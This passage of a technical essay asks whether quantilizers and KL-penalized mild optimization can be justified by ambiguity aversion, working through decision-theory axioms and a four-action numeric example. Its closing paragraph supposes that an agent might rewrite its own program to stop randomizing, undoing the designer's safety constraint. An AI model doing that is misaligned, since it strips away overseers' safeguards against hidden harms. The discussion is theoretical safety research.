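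*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) arrives at mildness through a different argument. In its model, a designer gives a proxy reward to an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes whatever reward it is given. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. The baseline is the best policy someone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. By contrast, a highly capable robot that maximizes a random reward might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between these two levels of performance.

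Their first theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big).$$

Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and α is the highest of these chances. The small number ε is roughly the performance from maximizing an uninformed reward, and Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. The factor 1/α arises because the agent needs a long list of acceptable outcomes in case most of them turn out to be unattainable.

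How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and α at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures. They suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome could take terabytes and a safe plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models, however, are useful because they generalize. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but not between them. The researchers argue that this would barely lower the requirement, but they assume that all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable in the same circumstances.

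The third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with a KL penalty whose base distribution is uniform over the best uninformed policies. If there is some chance that these policies really differ in value, then for any positive limit on information, however small, some proxy within the limit and some penalty strength together beat the base distribution on average. The average is over environments and true rewards, with no adversary.

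A short calculation shows why light pressure can help. Write v(a) for the true value g(a) − c(a). As the KL penalty weakens from its strongest setting, where β = 0, the average true value initially changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_p[v(a)]\bigg|_{\beta=0} = \mathrm{Cov}_\gamma\big(g(a),\,v(a)\big).$$

If the proxy and the true value are positively correlated under γ, a little optimization is therefore better than none. In the four-action example, suppose D has a hidden cost of 100 and the other actions have none. The covariance between the proxy and the true value is then 0.92. The average true value is 1.33 under imitation, rises to about 1.45 at 1/β = 5.6, and falls to −26 by 1/β = 1.

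The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist. It doesn't show whether a given proxy is suitable, how to find the right penalty strength, or how large the improvement will be. The KL-penalized policy also isn't the best one for someone who can make full use of the same information. A designer who knew about D's hidden cost would have the agent take C, for a true value of 8. Light pressure is the best choice on average for a designer who must fix the proxy in advance and can then adjust only how hard the agent pursues it. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing that restriction by letting the agent ask questions and update its objective as it learns about the world.

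## Is this a reason for ambiguity aversion?

An argument from Taylor's theorem to ambiguity aversion needs three premises:

1. The ambiguity set contains exactly the hidden costs that the evidence leaves open.
2. If the evidence leaves several possibilities open and gives no probabilities for them, it is rational to choose the option with the best worst case.
3. Against this ambiguity set, the option with the best worst case is a quantilizer.

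If all three are true, an agent in this position has a reason to quantilize, and the reason is aversion to ambiguity.

The theorem proves only the third premise. The first is a claim about γ and k that someone has to establish from records and tests. The second is a claim about rationality, which the proof assumes.

Mild optimization seems sensible, but the fact that the maxmin rule recommends it is not enough to justify the rule. The same rule recommends outright maximization if hidden costs have a low upper bound and hidden benefits have none. Ordinary expected utility also recommends moderate choices when high scores are unreliable. The second premise therefore needs other support, which decision theorists have tried to provide with axioms.

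### Axioms for the worst case

The standard axioms come from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published in a journal in 1989. The paper considers a person who chooses between *acts* without knowing the true state of the world. An act gives a lottery with known odds for each possible state.

Four of their six axioms are fairly ordinary. The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive. Preferences have no sudden jumps. An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The person isn't indifferent between all acts.

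The other two axioms concern mixtures. A half-and-half mixture of two acts gives, in each state, a fair coin toss between the lotteries that the acts give in that state. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the person is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black. Neither bet has known odds, but mixing them half and half gives a 50% chance of winning whichever ball is drawn.

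The usual independence axiom of expected utility implies that this mixture is no better than either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the axiom doesn't account for hedging. They replace it with *certainty independence*, which requires a preference between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third act, but only if that third act gives the same lottery in every state. Under their last axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, any mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

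They prove that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set 𝒞 of probability distributions over states such that the person ranks each act f by

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

The set is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If 𝒞 contains every distribution over the two colours, a bet on red is worth 0 and the mixture is worth half the prize.

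### Hidden costs as states

Taylor's problem fits this framework if each hidden cost function in the ambiguity set is a state and each policy is an act. In state c, policy p has an expected true value of E_p[g − c]. Let 𝒞 contain every probability distribution over these states. The worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst state, so

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}\big[\mathbb{E}_p[g-c]\big] \;=\; \min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_p[g-c].$$

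The right side is the policy's guaranteed value, so a quantilizer with the right q is what a person with these preferences would choose.

With four actions, five states are enough. Either there is no hidden cost, or one action carries the whole budget. Every other allowed cost is a weighted average of these five. With k = 0.1, the policies have these expected true values:

| Policy | No cost | All on A | All on B | All on C | All on D | Worst |
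|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Always B | 5 | 5 | 3.89 | 5 | 5 | 3.89 |
| Always C | 8 | 8 | 8 | −3.11 | 8 | −3.11 |
| Always D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −90 | −90 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 5.32 | 5.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 |

The quantilizer takes B 90% of the time, C 9% and D 1%. The average of those actions' worst cases, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.32. The quantilizer guarantees 4.32 because the budget is too small for all three worst cases to occur at once. The uncertainty aversion axiom allows a person to value this kind of hedging.

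So the maxmin rule is coherent, and its axioms are hard to dismiss individually, but they don't require anyone to quantilize. Ordinary expected utility satisfies all six, with a set 𝒞 that contains a single distribution. An agent that is certain there is a 1% chance that D carries the whole budget, and a 99% chance that there is no hidden cost, values D at 9 and takes it every time. An agent that thinks the chance is between 0% and 3%, and applies the maxmin rule, takes C every time. The second agent is averse to ambiguity and still doesn't quantilize. The maxmin rule produces the quantilizer only if 𝒞 contains every distribution over the allowed costs, which amounts to knowing the budget and nothing else.

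The theorem also doesn't support the first premise, because it derives the set 𝒞 from a person's preferences, not from the evidence. Two people with the same evidence can satisfy the axioms with different sets, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one set over the other. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues more generally that the proper role of such a theorem is to redescribe behaviour compactly, not to explain it.

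*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* distinguishes two senses of rational choice, which helps show how much the maxmin rule can justify. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. It is subjectively rational if its worst expected utility is at least as high, which means that nobody can convince the chooser that the choice is wrong. In the table, the quantilizer beats imitation in every column, so anyone who accepts the budget should prefer it to imitation. It beats the maximizer only in the column where D carries the cost. A designer can therefore defend choosing the quantilizer over the maximizer, but someone who prefers the maximizer because they think D is probably safe can defend that choice too.

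### Doubting a belief and limiting a policy

A sharp boundary around the ambiguity set is often hard to defend. Someone who thinks k is 0.01 rarely thinks that 0.011 is impossible. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace the boundary with a price. The person ranks acts by

$$\min_{P} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] + \mathrm{price}(P) \big\},$$

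where a high price marks a distribution that the person takes less seriously. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the special case where the price is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

This form can soften the budget in the four-action example. Suppose the designer estimates k at 0.01, and the opponent can exceed that by x at a penalty of 500x². A policy whose largest density ratio is R then loses up to R²/2,000 more than before. The best policy is still a quantilizer, but with q at about 0.045 instead of the 0.01 that is best when the estimate is taken as exact. It guarantees 5.48 if k is 0.01 and 3.50 if k is 0.1, while the quantilizer with q = 0.01 guarantees 7.2 and −1.8. The designer has to choose the penalty, though, and evidence about γ may be little help in deciding how fast it should rise.

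The best-known priced rule comes from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whose *multiplier preferences* are common in macroeconomics and finance. As Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, explains, the person has a best guess Q about the state of the world but doesn't fully trust it. The price of any other belief P is its KL divergence from Q:

$$\min_{P} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \big\}.$$

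A large θ means that the person trusts Q. As θ grows without limit, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

Hansen and Sargent's divergence looks very much like the KL penalty that developers use to train language models, but it compares two *beliefs* about the world, while the training penalty compares two *policies*, which are distributions over the agent's own actions. Their similarity is therefore not enough to conclude that the training penalty makes a model averse to ambiguity. The settings also work in opposite directions, because a larger θ makes a person less cautious and a larger 1/β keeps an agent closer to γ.

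For example, suppose an agent's best guess is that D has a 1% chance of a hidden cost of 100 and the other actions have none. By expected value, D is worth 9 and C is worth 8. With θ = 50, always taking D is worth only 6.90, because the opponent raises the chance of the cost to about 7%. The best policy is to take D about 35% of the time and C the rest, which is worth 8.20. The opponent then raises the chance to 2%, which makes C and D equally good. This agent is averse to ambiguity, but its calculation doesn't use γ, and it takes D about 350 times as often as γ does. By contrast, a KL-penalized agent stays near γ even if it trusts its beliefs completely.

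The policy penalty has its own ambiguity-averse reading, based on the opponent who changes rewards. If each change the opponent is allowed to make is treated as a state, the penalized objective is a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent may translate uncertainty about its reward into regularization this way. But this is a reason for the penalty only if the allowed changes match what the agent is uncertain about. The limit on those changes depends on γ, which may be unrelated to how well anyone knows the reward.

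Strzalecki also shows that caution doesn't have to come from doubt. He proves that multiplier preferences are exactly the priced preferences that also satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a choice between two acts never depends on the states where they give the same result. They have a second form as well, in which the person ranks acts by

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[-e^{-u(f)/\theta}\big].$$

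Here the agent has one belief, Q, and no opponent, but dislikes this kind of uncertainty more than it dislikes lotteries with known odds. Both forms lead to the same choices, so an observer who watched the agent mix C and D couldn't tell whether the agent doubted its best guess or trusted that guess and disliked the risk.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision maker who has a substantive motivation for each of their models but regards them all as simplifications. It gives axioms for a rule that extends maxmin to the case where every available model is wrong. This bears directly on the first premise, since a hidden cost that responds to the agent's policy may lie outside every model the designer wrote down. The paper then generalizes the rule to include a Bayesian version, so a designer can take misspecification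 seriously without accepting the second premise.

### Can a worst-case agent keep to a plan?

The strongest objections to the second premise concern what happens when new information arrives. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

In one of their examples, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A person can first pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. Either way, the person then learns whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red for a prize of 10. If the fee is 3, the best plan is to pay and then bet on red, which wins on 80 of the 120 balls and guarantees a value of 3.67. If the fee is 4, the best plan is not to pay and to bet on black, which guarantees 3.33.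 So a person who sticks to the best plan bets on red after paying and on black after not paying. In both cases the person knows that the ball is black or red and can win the same prize, so the choice depends on whether the fee has already been spent.

The person could instead ignore the plan and reconsider after the news. Once yellow is ruled out, the chance of black is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3. A person following the maxmin rule would then choose black, even if they had paid the fee in order to bet on red. Someone who foresees this change of mind may prefer not to hear the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose not to look at free data should be embarrassed.

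Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that this is a trade-off, not a contradiction. A theory can have any two of three properties in full, but not all three: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, judging the remaining options without regard to the past, and guaranteeing that people carry out their plans. The person avoids the news because hearing it would remove their ability to stick to the plan, not because they dislike information as such. Someone who could commit to any plan would never be worse off for hearing more, since they could plan to ignore it. In Siniscalchi's view, the embarrassment is a matter of the critics' own taste in models. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* adds that many of the critics' main arguments don't apply to several newer models.

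The reply shows that ambiguity aversion can be coherent over time, but not that anyone ought to be averse to ambiguity, which the second premise requires.

Quantilizers also avoid part of the objection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe a condition, due to Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, that rules out changes of mind. It requires that if the chance of each piece of news comes from one distribution in the set and the odds given that news come from another, the combined distribution is also in the set. The urn example fails this condition because the person knows that exactly a third of the balls are black, and some combinations give black a different chance. Taylor's set meets it for any news about hidden costs because the set contains every distribution over the allowed costs, including the combinations.

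A worst-case designer therefore has no reason to avoid tests. In the five-state example, suppose a test would reveal whether D carries the budget. If D does, the agent can safely take C for 8, and if not, it can take D for 10. The test therefore raises the value the agent can guarantee in advance from 4.32 to 8.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why Ellsberg's choices seem so natural. In ordinary life, people who offer bets often know more than the people who accept them, or can influence the odds. Caution is sensible in such cases, and people may carry the habit over to experiments where nobody can manipulate anything. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 95% of the subjects who failed to combine known probabilities correctly were averse to ambiguity, while 96% of those who combined them correctly were indifferent to it.

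If that is right, the case for worst-case reasoning depends on whether the agent faces someone who could take advantage of it. A trading agent that buys from better-informed sellers, or faces a rival who sets traps, has a strategic reason for caution, and game theory can help work out how much. A crash that nobody is planning gives no such reason. The striking correlation in Halevy's experiment is evidence about why people are averse to ambiguity, but it can't settle whether a careful person could have good reasons to be.

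### Before and after the draw

Much of the quantilizer's guarantee comes from randomizing, and decision theorists disagree about whether randomizing protects against ambiguity. In a 1961 reply to Ellsberg, Howard Raiffa pointed out that a person facing an urn of unknown composition can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning is then 50% whatever the urn contains, so the person need not pay extra for an urn with known proportions.

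This works if the coin toss comes after the state of the world in the calculation, so that the person averages over the coin for each possible urn and then looks for the worst urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler define mixtures this way, and Taylor's problem has the same order because the opponent sees the policy but not the action. A pessimist could instead find the worst urn for each result of the coin and then average. The coin is then useless, because the person expects to lose whichever colour it picks. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey argued in 1996 that a person can be averse to uncertainty without preferring to randomize, depending on how the model represents the random device.

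In the four-action example, the second order lowers the quantilizer's value from 4.32 to 2.32. Under that order, no mixture can be worth more than its best action, so the best policy is to take B every time, which is worth 3.89. The third premise therefore depends on the order. Taylor's order is the natural one for hidden costs that are already fixed, since a crash-prone strategy doesn't become more dangerous when it is picked at random. The second order is right for a rival who can see the draw before the agent acts.

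Even with fixed costs, the guarantee applies to the policy, not to the action it draws. Suppose the quantilizer draws D, which has a probability of one in a hundred and a worst case of −90. An agent that then applied the maxmin rule again would prefer to redraw, because a fresh draw guarantees 4.32. It would also prefer to redraw after drawing B, which guarantees only 3.89, and if it could always redraw without penalty, it would never act.

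This is the change of mind that Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain about, and their test shows that it comes from the agent learning its own draw. News about costs is harmless to a worst-case agent. When the draw is part of the description, each distribution in the set combines the known odds of the draw with some distribution over costs, and the costs don't depend on the draw. Combining two of these distributions can produce one in which D is costly exactly when the agent draws D. That distribution isn't in the set, so the condition fails.

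If the agent can't commit to its draw, its best option is to take B every time. It would therefore give up as much as 0.43, the difference between 4.32 and 3.89, for a device that carried out the draw before the agent could look. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would see this as another absurd sacrifice to avoid information, while Siniscalchi would see it as a reasonable sacrifice for commitment.

The guarantee also applies only to the average. If D carries the whole budget, the quantilizer still has a 1% chance of a true value of −90. Over 10,000 separate trades whose costs add up, the average would probably be close to 4.32, and an investor could treat the bad draws as a running expense. But an agent that makes one irreversible decision gets a single draw. Its designer must be willing to accept a known 1% chance of disaster for the sake of the average, and aversion to *unknown* odds is not a reason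 to accept it.

Nehring uses randomization differently, as a check on arbitrary choices. Blaise is deciding whether to adopt one of many rival faiths. If some god exists, the right faith is worth 9, a wrong one −11 and a secular life −10. If no god exists, any faith is worth −1 and a secular life 0. Each faith is tempting on its own, because it would be much better than a secular life if it were the right one. But with more than 20 to choose from, picking one at random has a lower expected value than a secular life, whether or not a god exists. Since Blaise has no grounds for preferring one faith to another, picking one for the colour of the priests' robes is no better justified than picking at random.

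Nehring considers this kind of *robustness* the rational response to ambiguity, and ambiguity aversion only a "semi-rational" one. The argument has some force against an agent that picks one of many equally promising strategies on a whim. But it doesn't lead to quantilization, because Blaise concludes that he should not choose any of the tempting options, and a quantilizer draws from them.

### Whose caution is it?

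A quantilizer has no trouble with its draw, because it never reconsiders. The designer made the commitment by writing the program.

A mild optimizer doesn't have to be averse to ambiguity. Suppose a quantilizer whose proxy utility is expected winnings faces Ellsberg's three-colour urn. If it gives each colour a probability of exactly 1/3, it ranks a bet on red and a bet on black as equal, so it isn't averse to ambiguity, although it is as mild as any other quantilizer. An agent can also be averse to ambiguity without being mild. For example, the maxmin rule can favour the maximizer when the ceiling on hidden costs is low.

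The theorem is most plausible as a *rationale* for the agent when some actions are so rare that the evidence can't support a probability. A Bayesian agent then has to rely mostly on its prior, while an agent that uses only the budget relies on the one number for which it may have evidence. The second agent's preferences satisfy a coherent set of axioms, it welcomes tests that could reveal where the costs lie, and it can keep to its plan if it can commit to the draw. Quantilizing is a reasonable choice for such an agent, but this argument covers only agents with that little evidence. Someone who thinks every rational agent must have a prior, however rough, will reject the second premise, which the theorem can't support.

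If we read the theorem as a conditional guarantee for the designer, it doesn't require ambiguity aversion. Suppose a developer, a regulator and an outside critic disagree about which actions are dangerous. One suspects C, another suspects D, and the third suspects B. If each of them expects an average hidden cost of at most 0.1 under γ, each must agree that the quantilizer's expected true value is at least 4.32. They can all be ordinary Bayesians, because the calculation uses only their expected costs. They share no such guarantee for the maximizer, since someone who assigns the whole cost budget to D values the maximizer at −90.

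The obvious reply is that a guarantee alone doesn't determine which policy to use. A designer who picks the quantilizer because it has the highest guarantee is applying the maxmin rule, so the second premise now applies to the designer instead of the agent. This is true of Taylor's 2016 theorem, but much less so of the 2015 version, in which the designer sets the limit on cost in advance. The worst-case limit is then a safety requirement, like a building code that an engineer has to meet before looking for the cheapest design. A designer could adopt the requirement because the people who would bear the cost never agreed to the designer's probabilities. This reason concerns responsibility to others, so it applies even to a designer who is indifferent to ambiguity in private decisions.

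If all the caution comes from the designer, the designer also has to preserve it. An agent that doesn't accept the worst-case argument for itself may have an incentive to rewrite its program to stop randomizing, so the designer has to rely on the agent being unable, or very unlikely, to do so.
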